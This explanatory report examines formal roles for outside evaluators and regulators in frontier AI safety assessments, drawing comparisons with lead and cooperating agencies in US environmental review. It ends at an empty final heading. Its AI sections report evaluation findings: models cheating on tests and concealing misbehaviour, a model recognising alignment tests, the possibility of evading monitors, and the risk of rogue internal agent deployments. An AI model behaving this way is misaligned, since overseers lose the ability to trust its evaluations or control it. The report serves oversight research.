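# Formal roles for external evaluators and regulators in frontier AI safety assessments

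## What a frontier AI safety assessment is and who controls it

A frontier AI safety assessment is a developer's documented judgement of the severe risks from one of its models, or from its own use of that model, together with the evidence for that judgement. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose systems; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind write these assessments themselves, but outside organisations contribute to many of them. These include non-profit evaluators such as METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Any access these organisations have beyond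 the public's usually comes from a one-off contract whose terms stay private. Whether they can gain rights that a developer cannot take back depends on law and institutional design as much as on testing technique.

### What developers assess, and when

The rules for an assessment usually sit in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which risks the developer looks for, at what level of capability it will act, and what it will then do. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them set capability thresholds. The most common concerns are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some companies add large-scale manipulation, or models that deceive the people who run them. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model "High" for biology if it can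 give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, relative to the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a process with two stages. In the first, a capability assessment, staff test whether the model crosses a threshold. For biology, they might ask it about the laboratory protocols that experts regard as the bottleneck in making a weapon. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and guarding the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) more closely. In the second stage, a mitigation assessment, testers may try to break those safeguards, and the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Every step requires judgement. For example, a model that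 does well on the biology questions may be able to help build a weapon, or it may just know a lot of microbiology, and testers can't tell which from the score alone.

Alignment and internal use fit less neatly into that sequence. In an alignment assessment, testers look for signs that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, or hides what it is doing. Internal use is when a company uses a model for its own work, such as research, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if no customer has used it. METR found that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level. An outside evaluator who starts in the week before a public launch is late to assess the risks of internal use.

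The results appear mainly in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model's release and reports the tests on that model. A risk report is issued periodically and presents the developer's argument about how large the overall risks from its models are. An external evaluator's findings may appear in a section of the system card, as METR's did for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, or in the evaluator's own post, or they may never be published.

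### Evaluation, review, audit and inspection

People in the field use terms such as "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a particular test or measurement and "assessment" for the broader judgement, which may also draw on documents and interviews. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any analysis of a model or the organisation that runs it, and reserve "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true.

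An example shows the differences. Suppose a developer writes that its model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. An external evaluator tests the model and reports what it got the model to do. A reviewer reads the developer's own tests and reasoning and judges whether the conclusion follows. An auditor checks whether the company met a stated standard, such as a law or the developer's own safety framework. This could include checking whether staff ran the tests they promised on time and whether the required safeguards went live. An inspector, normally a public official, uses a legal power to examine things directly, whether or not the company would have chosen to show them.

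These people can reach different answers about the same model without any of them being wrong. For example, a company can pass an audit against a weak framework even though its model is dangerous, and an evaluator can find nothing alarming in a model whose developer ignored many of its own rules. So readers learn very little when a company announces only that outsiders "assessed" a release.

Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model, whatever kind of assessment they are doing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an outside evaluator sends inputs to the model and receives its outputs through an API, a software interface. Access still counts as black-box if the developer adds extras such as the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning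 it writes out before it answers) or a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes it refuse. Grey-box access gives the evaluator some access to the model's internals. The evaluator can, for example, see the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word, or train the model further on their own data. White-box access opens everything, including the activations inside the network and the gradients that developers use to adjust it.

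Employee-like access is comparable to that of the developer's own risk-assessment staff, who can open internal documents, look up past incidents and ask colleagues questions. Embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company, is one way to provide it. A regulator could also demand it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, describes draft EU rules that would give the European Commission access to a provider's model weights, hosting infrastructure and system state, along with every level of access the provider gives its own employees.

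These do not form a single scale, since someone with full white-box access to a model could still have no idea whether the company's monitoring of its own agents works. METR (2026) ran into this limit in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model was fairly open in how it cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved less, it might have improved, or it might have learned to evade the monitors. METR thinks nobody can tell which through ordinary testing before release, because the evidence is in the company's internal systems.

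### What the lead developer decides

Early evaluations show why the terms of an assessment matter. In 2023 OpenAI gave ARC Evals, the group that became METR, early access to several versions of GPT-4. The evaluators could not fine-tune the model, and they never had the final version, which had a longer context length and other improvements. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgement would need further experiments with fine-tuning and the final version. Some observers nonetheless took METR for an auditor. METR corrected them in May 2024, describing its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. It said it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform deployment decisions.

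Access has improved a good deal since then. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, the raw chain of thought and written answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's practices. Developers' control over the process has changed less. In a voluntary arrangement, the lead developer (the company that scopes, carries out and signs the assessment of its own model) still decides whether to invite outside evaluators, which ones to invite and what to ask of them. It also decides which version of the model to give them, for how long and with what access, what they may publish, and what to do about the findings. An evaluator can negotiate any of these terms, but its main leverage is the ability to walk away.

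If the developer invites nobody before release, outsiders can test only the commercial product, after launch. Guardrails then hide what the model could do without them, and limits on the rate of requests may leave too few runs for a statistically sound result, as Charnock and colleagues note. An outsider might find that the product refuses dangerous requests but learn nothing about whether the model could carry them out.

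The choice of evaluator partly determines which risks get outside scrutiny. METR specialises in autonomous work and AI research, Apollo Research looks for scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own ends), and a biosecurity group would focus on biological risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report from studies of early audit practice that in many supposedly external assessments the developer selected and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and might be able to veto negative results. They add that such conditions tend to favour fast quantitative methods over slower investigation. An assessor hoping for another contract also has an incentive to avoid findings the developer would dislike, even without being asked to.

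The scope of an assessment limits what an external evaluator can find. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three jobs: confirming the developer's own work, testing its claims by independent methods, and supplementing its staff with expertise they lack. An evaluator who only reviews the developer's methods can spot that a biology quiz measures the wrong thing, but will miss errors that appear only when the tests are run. An evaluator who reads the full safety argument sees how the safeguards were designed, which may differ from how they work in practice. The Forum acknowledges both limits. An evaluator whose brief covers only the model will have nothing to report on how the company handles security or launch decisions.

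The model version matters because, as GPT-4 illustrated, a later version may be more capable than the one tested. It also matters whether safeguards are active during testing. An evaluator who tests only the model with safeguards cannot tell whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it, and the difference becomes important if a user later finds a way around the safeguards.

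How much time evaluators get is perhaps the easiest of these decisions to measure. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less fall back on existing tools and find the obvious problems. Such evaluators can seldom build new tests, adapt old ones or rerun the ones that failed. But a model may change so much during a long evaluation that the results describe a version the company never releases. The computing budget also affects what evaluators find. When UK AISI raised the budget in a test of simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance rose by up to 59%,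 so a report based on the smaller budget would have understated the model's ability to carry out attacks. OpenAI notes that performance was still rising at the top of the range.

Access can change an evaluator's conclusions. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might lead to the removal of its capabilities or block its deployment. The model answered correctly, but Apollo could also read its reasoning traces, and in 52% of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test, against none in the comparison condition. Without the traces, Apollo would have missed this reason to doubt the result. Reasoning traces also help evaluators find cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases of it. Cheating greatly affected METR's results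 for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate was about 11 hours when cheating was scored as failure and over 270 hours when it was scored as success, which is the figure an evaluator who missed the cheating would have published. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an error range so wide that METR trusted none of the three estimates.

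Information about the model is also a form of access. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" before evaluating GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But the answers were still the developer's statements about itself, so an evaluator who relies on them has a better-informed opinion but not a fully independent one.

Practice and legal position differ most clearly over publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR writes that its understanding with OpenAI was informal, that the review concerned confidentiality, and that METR changed no conclusions or tone as a result. It also writes that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Going by a list from METR's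 Lucas Sato, the redactions in the GPT-5 report were modest: details of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and context about an interim report.

There is little reason to doubt METR on this, but a right to block publication makes the published evidence less reliable even when nobody uses it, because readers can't tell whether anything is missing. Suppose four of ten evaluators find worrying results, and developers suppress two of those four reports. The public then sees two worrying reports out of eight, or 25%, when the true rate is 40%. Readers who know suppression is possible have to discount all eight reports, including the honest ones.

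The last stage of an assessment is the developer's response. Developers do act on what outsiders find. Brundage and colleagues, for example, cite problems that UK AISI and CAISI discovered before release and that developers then addressed. But developers have no obligation to respond, and Ziosi and colleagues find little consensus on how they should disclose or act on external results. If a developer neither fixes a flaw nor explains why it disagrees, the evaluator can say that the flaw existed in the version it tested, but not whether it remains in the version on sale.

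### The case for leaving the developer in charge

The Frontier Model Forum represents companies with an obvious interest in who controls assessments, but its case for internal assessment deserves serious consideration. Internal teams know their systems and how they were developed. To replicate even one result, an outsider needs a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and small differences in settings can change the outcome. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed better on long cyber tasks when the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps track of its work, preserved relevant context as the session grew. An outsider with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model's capabilities and given false reassurance. On this argument, an evaluator who works at arm's length from the developer may underestimate the danger, which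 is the error safety advocates fear.

Giving assessors access also creates security risks. Weights and training data are valuable to competitors and hostile states, and a detailed account of how safeguards work would also help someone defeat them. The Forum therefore wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any, and then to receive the minimum the job requires. Charnock and colleagues want wider access but agree that the danger is real. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its architecture, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next.

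The Forum also argues that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, that their methods differ, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. It says outside assessment can complement a company's safety processes and governance but cannot replace them. One could go further than the Forum and argue that a right of access for outsiders would give bodies of uneven quality influence over major decisions while the company remained responsible. Even METR has some sympathy for informal arrangements. It said of the GPT-5.6 Sol work that it was glad to try out the mechanics of third-party evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

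Evaluators and their allies respond first that developers have a conflict of interest, which deep knowledge of their systems does not remove. In the keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence described a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues explain that the company racing for capability and market position also decides whether its precautions suffice, and that its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow the scope or sign off early.

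Developers can also share their knowledge of a model with external evaluators. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on how to get the strongest performance from its models, and METR received a setup guide for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can share confidential material too, with controls. Charnock and colleagues list interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, on-site reading rooms, expiring accounts, and access logs. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers.

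The reply is weaker on the supply of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and graded levels of assurance, but they concede that the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Several of their co-authors work for evaluators that would gain from greater demand for audits. Ziosi and colleagues, who share the worry about independence, observe that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can do rigorous external evaluation. A law that immediately required outside assessment of every frontier model might well lead to some bad assessments.

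Still, the developers' arguments support less control than developers now have. The need for secrecy justifies a right to redact specified kinds of confidential detail from an outsider's report, but not the outsider's conclusions about risk, unless a conclusion would itself reveal the secret. Superior knowledge is a good reason for the developer to run the assessment, but not for letting it choose its own critic or ignore what the critic finds. The shortage of competent assessors seems to me the best of the three arguments, but it only supports shifting control to outsiders gradually.

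### Formal roles and the six points

An organisation has a formal role in an assessment when it has written rights and duties that the developer cannot change or withdraw at will. A developer can treat an evaluator well without giving it such a role. METR had generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol and, by its own account, freedom over its conclusions, but it had no right to demand either from OpenAI. A formal role also does not change who leads the assessment. In US environmental review, "cooperating agencies" have a recognised role in an assessment that another agency leads and is responsible for. An evaluator or public authority could have a similar role in an assessment led by an AI developer.

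Six points separate a formal role from a courtesy, and they apply equally to a contract, a company policy and a statute.

| Point | Question | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chooses the outsider? | The developer picks and pays | A law or public body names the outsider or sets the conditions for choosing one |
| Access | What can the outsider see, and for how long? | A few days with an API | Employee-like access for a stated minimum period |
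| Duty to answer | Must the developer respond to the outsider's views? | It may ignore them | It must reply in writing, with reasons |
| Publication | What may the outsider publish? | Whatever the developer approves | Its own conclusions, subject to a narrow redaction right |
| Duties of the outsider | What does the outsider owe? | Confidentiality | Confidentiality, competence, disclosure of conflicts and methods, and timely work |
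| Remedy | What happens if the developer refuses? | The outsider can complain or leave | The dispute goes to a board, regulator or court with power to act |

Most of the argument concerns what developers must do, but external evaluators have duties too, and these address the Frontier Model Forum's worries about security and quality. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between the industry and audit work. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. An evaluator under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement may be unable to meet that standard, so evaluators who must disclose their methods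 also need the right to publish them.

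## Lead and cooperating agencies in US environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Often several agencies must make decisions about the same project. A gas pipeline, for example, may need a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), permission from the Forest Service to cross a national forest, and a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to cross streams. One agency leads the review, and others can join it as cooperating agencies if they have legal authority over the project or expertise that the lead lacks. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that oversees the Act, set out these roles in regulations in 1978, and Congress added a version of them to the Act in 2023.

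### What triggers a review

NEPA covers federal agencies' actions, so it applies to a private project only if the project needs something from the federal government, such as a permit, funding or the use of public land. Most federal actions never get a full study. Each agency keeps a list of categorical exclusions, types of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment, and can approve these without a further document. The Clean Air Task Force (2026), a climate non-profit, found that 91% of energy-related federal actions were categorically excluded. An agency also doesn't have to prepare a document if it has no discretion to consider environmental factors, or if the document would clearly conflict with another law.

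If the agency expects no significant effect, or doesn't know whether there will be one, it writes an environmental assessment, a short public document that ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare an environmental impact statement. If a significant effect is reasonably foreseeable, the agency must prepare an impact statement. The statement sets out the likely effects, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives (including doing nothing), and any resources the project would permanently use up. Excluding appendices, an assessment may run to 75 pages and an impact statement to 150, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project.

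The agency does not then have to choose the least harmful option. If an impact statement finds that a dam would destroy a fishery, the agency can still approve the dam, as long as it first took what courts call a "hard look" at the damage. In 2025 the Supreme Court described NEPA as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*). So a project could go ahead even if a cooperating agency won every argument about the document's contents.

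### How section 107 divides the work

The 2023 amendments to NEPA added section 107, which appears in Title 42 of the U.S. Code as section 4336a. This was Congress's first attempt to define the roles of lead and cooperating agencies by statute. Congress amended NEPA again in December 2026.

Under that text, federal agencies that take part in the same project choose the lead among themselves, by letter or memorandum. They weigh five factors: how large each agency's involvement is, whether it can approve or reject the project, what it knows about the environmental effects, how long it will be involved, and at what stage. They can also appoint a state, tribal or local agency as a joint lead.

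If no agency takes the lead, anyone substantially affected as a result, such as a company waiting for its permit, can ask the agencies in writing to name one. If the agencies still can't agree after 45 days, the company can ask CEQ to decide, submitting a precise description of the project and a detailed statement assessing each agency against the five factors. The agencies have 20 days to respond, and CEQ must choose a lead within 40 days of the request. A deadlock should therefore last no more than about three months after the first written request.

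Section 107 has no such procedure for an agency that wants to be a cooperating agency. The lead "may" designate any federal, state, tribal or local agency that has jurisdiction by law or special expertise on one of the project's environmental effects. The Council on Environmental Quality (2016) defined jurisdiction by law as the authority to approve, veto or finance all or part of a proposal, and special expertise as a related statutory responsibility, mission or programme experience. An agency that meets either test still needs the lead to designate it. The Regulatory Review's *Lack of Coordination Threatens Environmental Policy* credits the 2023 law with letting state, local and tribal governments request cooperating status, but section 107 only lets them request the designation of a lead agency. Private organisations can't become cooperating agencies, however expert they are, and the same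 restriction would exclude most AI evaluators. Private organisations can still submit studies and comments as members of the public when the lead announces an impact statement.

The lead agency must invite cooperating agencies to take part as early as practicable, consult them on the schedule, meet with any that ask, and consider any analysis or proposal they produce. Cooperating agencies may comment until a date the lead sets in the schedule. Where practicable, all the agencies evaluate the project in a single document, so that FERC and the Forest Service, for example, don't publish separate reviews of the same pipeline. But section 107 doesn't give cooperating agencies a right to see the lead's data or early drafts, or to receive a written answer.

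Section 107 sets much firmer rules about time. The lead agency has one year to complete an assessment and two years to complete an impact statement, counted from the earliest of several events, such as the public notice that it intends to prepare the statement. It can extend a deadline only after consulting the applicant, and only by as much time as the work needs. Each year it must also report the deadlines it missed to Congress and explain why. The project sponsor (the company or public body that wants to build) can take a late agency to court, and the court will normally set a new deadline within 90 days. A cooperating agency has no comparable remedy if the lead ignores its analysis. The lead therefore has a stronger legal incentive to finish on time than to settle a scientific disagreement with a cooperating agency.

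The lead agency does not fully control the schedule. If it sees that another agency will be late with a permit, it must notify that agency and ask it to catch up, but the other agency decides what steps are appropriate.

The sponsor can also write the document itself, under the lead agency's supervision. Every lead agency must have procedures for this and may give the sponsor guidance and help. This puts the sponsor in roughly the position of an AI developer assessing its own model, except that a public agency must independently evaluate the result and take responsibility for its contents. Cooperating agencies may have less influence over such a document. Legal Planet's *Centralizing Environmental Reviews under NEPA's New Section 107*, which compares the new section with the older regulations, points out that they might not be involved until the comment stage. By then the sponsor has already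 chosen the methods and gathered the data.

### From using an analysis to considering it

The earlier CEQ regulations required the lead agency to use the environmental analysis and proposals of cooperating agencies "to the maximum extent practicable". Section 107 requires it only to "give consideration to" them, a standard Legal Planet describes as much weaker.

Suppose a state wildlife agency submits a study showing that a new road would cut off an elk migration route, while the lead agency's consultant has a simpler study that finds little effect. Under the old wording, the lead would have started from the state's study and needed a practical reason not to use it, such as data that did not cover the whole route. Under the new wording, the lead must read and weigh the state's study but can still choose its consultant's. This shifts the burden of justification from the lead to the expert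 agency, which must now persuade the lead to use its work.

The regulations also had a separate section on responses to comments, listed in the table of contents reproduced by the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. An agency had to respond in the final impact statement to the substantive comments it received, even if only to explain why it was changing nothing. Section 107 has no equivalent. This may be the more serious of the two losses, because a lead agency that must explain itself in public will find it harder to reject good work for bad reasons.

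The change does save effort. Under the old regulations, cooperating agencies had to take part at their own expense and lend staff when the lead agency asked. Legal Planet notes that section 107 drops both obligations, which matters to a small state office or a tribe with few environmental staff. The lead agency can also choose one method without having to show that a different one was impracticable. A review with a clear decision-maker will probably also finish sooner than one in which several agencies must reconcile their models.

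Legal Planet lists several drawbacks to this change. The lead agency has less outside expertise to draw on, and the other agencies feel less committed to the result. The choice of lead also matters more, so agencies may fight harder over the role and send more disputes to CEQ. An agency that the lead has overruled can cause problems later through its comments or its own permits, so some of the time saved during the review may be lost afterward. Legal Planet does not decide whether the change is an improvement overall, and the answer probably depends on how much power the overruled agency has.

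### Where a cooperating agency's leverage comes from

A cooperating agency's best leverage comes mostly from laws other than NEPA. If a project needs the agency's permit, the agency can refuse to grant it. Section 104 of NEPA preserves this power by leaving intact any duty under other laws to consult another agency or wait for its recommendation or certification. Legal Planet gives the example of the Fish and Wildlife Service, which helps enforce the Endangered Species Act. If the lead agency disregards the Service's views about a rare species, the Service may decline to certify that the project poses "no jeopardy" to that species.

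A cooperating agency's power therefore depends heavily on how it qualifies for that status. An agency with jurisdiction by law can hold up the project, which gives it leverage from the start, while one with only special expertise must persuade the lead agency or find someone else who can put pressure on it.

An agency with its own decision to make can also write its own review. Section 107 calls for one document "to the extent practicable", which Legal Planet reads as leaving room for a dissatisfied agency to write a separate one. The lead agency would then have to defend its findings against a second government document on the same project.

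Agencies that cannot withhold a permit depend more on their comments. Section 102 of NEPA, as reproduced by the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), requires the lead agency to consult every federal agency that has jurisdiction or special expertise, and obtain its comments, before completing an impact statement. The lead can keep an expert federal agency out of the drafting by not giving it cooperating status, but must still obtain its comments. The views of agencies that set and enforce environmental standards then go to the President, CEQ and the public with the statement.

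Once a comment is public, opponents of the project can use it in court. A judge in a NEPA case asks whether the lead agency's decision was reasonable given the record before it. If that record contains a detailed objection from the government's own hydrologists, the lead agency can't easily dismiss the point as an opponent's exaggeration. Federal agencies seldom sue one another, so a landowner, a state or an environmental group usually has to bring the case. If nobody sues, the comment may have no effect.

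The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can also escalate objections beyond the lead agency. Section 309 of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review other agencies' major proposals and publish its comments. If it finds a proposal unsatisfactory for public health, welfare or environmental quality, it must publish that finding and refer the matter to CEQ. CEQ's former regulations set criteria and a procedure for these referrals, which took place before the lead agency made its decision. CEQ could mediate or make recommendations, but it could not veto the project. A referral was useful because it moved the dispute to the White House, where the lead agency could no longer decide alone whether to act on the EPA's objections.

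### The Mountain Valley Pipeline

A dispute over the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries gas from West Virginia to Virginia, illustrates several of these sources of leverage. FERC led the environmental review. The Forest Service was a cooperating agency and also had its own decision to make, because the route crossed the Jefferson National Forest. During the review, Forest Service staff questioned the developer's estimates of how much sediment construction would wash into streams and doubted that the planned erosion controls would work as well as claimed.

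The Forest Service then dropped its objections, adopted FERC's impact statement as its own and approved the crossing. Environmental groups sued, and in 2018 the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled that the Forest Service had breached NEPA by adopting the statement. The Regulatory Review reports that the court found the agency had adopted it to speed up the project, which is not a reason that NEPA recognises. The Forest Service had to further assess the effects on streams.

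The Forest Service's jurisdiction over the forest was crucial because it gave the court a separate approval to strike down. If the agency had been only an expert adviser on rivers, the challengers would have had to attack FERC's decision directly. The Forest Service's earlier comments also mattered, because they let the challengers argue from the agency's own doubts. But a formal role does little good if the body that holds it gives up its leverage under pressure, as the Forest Service did. The question was reopened only because outsiders had a right to sue.

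The litigation did not stop the pipeline. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia secured a provision to expedite it in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, the same law that added section 107 to NEPA. Supporters of permitting reform can fairly point to the delay, since The Regulatory Review puts the median NEPA lawsuit at 23 months. The article concludes instead that earlier and better coordination would have avoided the lawsuit. It's hard to be sure of that, because the Forest Service had already raised its concerns during the review, and the problem was that it later abandoned them without an adequate explanation.

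### How often agencies take part

*The Fourth Report on Cooperating Agencies* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2016) gives figures for impact statements begun and assessments completed in each fiscal year from 2012 to 2015.

| Fiscal year | Impact statements | With cooperating agencies | Assessments | With cooperating agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 244 | 46.7% | 13,205 | 4.0% |
| 2013 | 179 | 42.5% | 12,567 | 8.3% |
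| 2014 | 137 | 48.9% | 11,308 | 8.3% |
| 2015 | 261 | 65.9% | 11,353 | 4.8% |

Over the four years, 52% of impact statements had at least one cooperating agency. For assessments, the share calculated from the yearly figures is 6.3%, although the report gives a total of 6.8%. The share for impact statements may be too low because CEQ did not record agencies that joined after the year a review began.

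In 2015, the Department of Transportation had cooperating agencies on about 95% of its impact statements, Interior on about 90% and Agriculture on 38%. Housing and Urban Development, Justice and State had no cooperating agencies. Some of this variation must reflect the kind of project each department handles, since a highway is more likely than a housing grant to involve land that another agency manages.

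Lead agencies most often told the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) that they had designated no cooperating agencies because no other body had the necessary jurisdiction or expertise. CEQ's covering report also lists a lack of training, time or staff as a major reason. Some agencies never replied to an invitation, and others preferred to help informally. CEQ's regulations at the time required federal agencies to put any refusal in writing, so refusals were at least documented. The lack of staff is perhaps the most worrying reason, because an agency that can't spare anyone can't use its right to take part.

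Help from other agencies can come too late if it is informal. The Regulatory Review describes the Bureau of Prisons, part of the Justice Department, as an agency that collaborates only informally, in the later stages of a review. The Bureau planned a $444 million prison in Letcher County, Kentucky. A commenter on the draft impact statement said that the Bureau had not looked closely enough at water quality, normally a matter for the Army Corps of Engineers, or at mining, normally a matter for the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement. Opponents used both omissions in a lawsuit. The Bureau later withdrew its decision, citing new information that might be relevant to the environmental analysis. It did not give the omissions as a reason, but the two agencies could have pointed them out before the Bureau released the draft.

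CEQ acknowledged that its percentages don't measure whether cooperation improved a review. They count an agency that sent one email the same as one that rewrote the chapter on groundwater. The Regulatory Review cites better evidence from Tyler Scott of the University of California, Davis, who found that infrastructure projects with collaborative teams had better environmental outcomes, and that the best-coordinated teams gained most. Projects with well-coordinated teams may also differ in other ways, such as funding or local opposition, so cooperation might not account for the whole difference.

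### The rules since 2025

CEQ has withdrawn the regulations behind most of this practice. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration*, that CEQ had no authority to issue them. A district court in North Dakota then blocked the Biden administration's latest revision on similar grounds. In February 2025 CEQ withdrew all its NEPA regulations through an interim rule, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), which took effect on 11 April. A second rule of the same title (2026) made the withdrawal final, without changes, on 8 January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, CEQ said that none of the public comments had changed its view that it could not bind other agencies.

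Each agency now relies mainly on its own procedures. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) issued guidance and a template in September 2025, but the guidance is not binding, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). The Regulatory Review found that early drafts of the new procedures did not mention cooperation between agencies or governments. CEQ has also withdrawn a memorandum that encouraged agencies to use cooperating status more widely, including for some longer assessments (CEQ, 2002).

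The duty to consider a cooperating agency's analysis remains because Congress wrote it into the statute. The stronger duty to use that analysis existed only in regulations, and CEQ removed it in 45 days without a vote in Congress. Any agency can restore the stronger duty in its own procedures, but it would then be setting the rules for its own conduct as lead agency and could change them when they became inconvenient. EPA's duty to comment and refer also remains in the Clean Air Act, though the CEQ procedure for referrals is gone.

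The Supreme Court weakened the influence of comments in the same period. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had approved a proposal by a coalition of Utah counties for a railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. An appeals court held that the Board should have studied the effects of the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway would make possible. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 on 29 May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The Court held that NEPA did not require the Board to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that the appeals court had not given the Board the substantial deference due in NEPA cases.

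Both parts of the decision help a lead agency that disagrees with a cooperating agency. If the cooperating agency's concern is about a related project, the lead agency can treat it as outside the review. If the concern is about the project under review, a judge will usually accept the lead agency's technical choice as long as the agency explained it reasonably. A court could probably still fault an agency that, like the Forest Service, dropped its own objections for no good reason, because there would be no reasoned judgement to defer to.

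Even a successful challenge may now achieve less. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, reads the decision as possibly endorsing a remedy in which courts send the document back for more work but leave the project's approval in place, and expects more projects to go ahead even when judges find an error. A sponsor that can keep building while the lead agency corrects the document has much less reason to fear a critical comment in the record.

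The statute changed again on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It is the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Labour unions, fossil fuel groups and the clean energy industry supported it. Many environmental groups and many Native American tribes, whose governments can be cooperating agencies, opposed it. The senators who introduced the bill on 30 September planned to amend it further, so the enacted provisions may differ from the version lawyers analysed that autumn.

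In that version, the lead agency would have a greater role in defining the project's purpose, the alternatives and the foreseeable effects, and cooperating agencies would generally have less input, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026). The lead would consider only alternatives that met the sponsor's goals, plus the option of doing nothing. It might therefore rule out a different route favoured by a wildlife agency before anyone studied it.

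The bill also set deadlines for naming both lead and cooperating agencies, whereas section 107 had none for naming cooperating agencies. The National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026) explains that a project sponsor could ask the chair of CEQ to settle disagreements over these roles, and that no court could review the chair's decision. Opponents of a project would have 150 days to challenge the review or the permits. Agencies with permits of their own could still refuse them, but would have to act within 90 to 120 days after the environmental review ended.

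## METR's joint review of four AI companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models and confidential information to METR, which chose the question, did the analysis and wrote the assessment. This is close to the reverse of US environmental review, in which outside agencies contribute to a document that the lead agency controls. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on 19 May.

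METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An agent here is a model that works through a long task by itself, for example by writing and running code. Because the risk arises from internal use, METR assessed the companies over a fixed period instead of testing a single release. It designed the exercise so that it could be repeated regularly.

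### How METR ran the review

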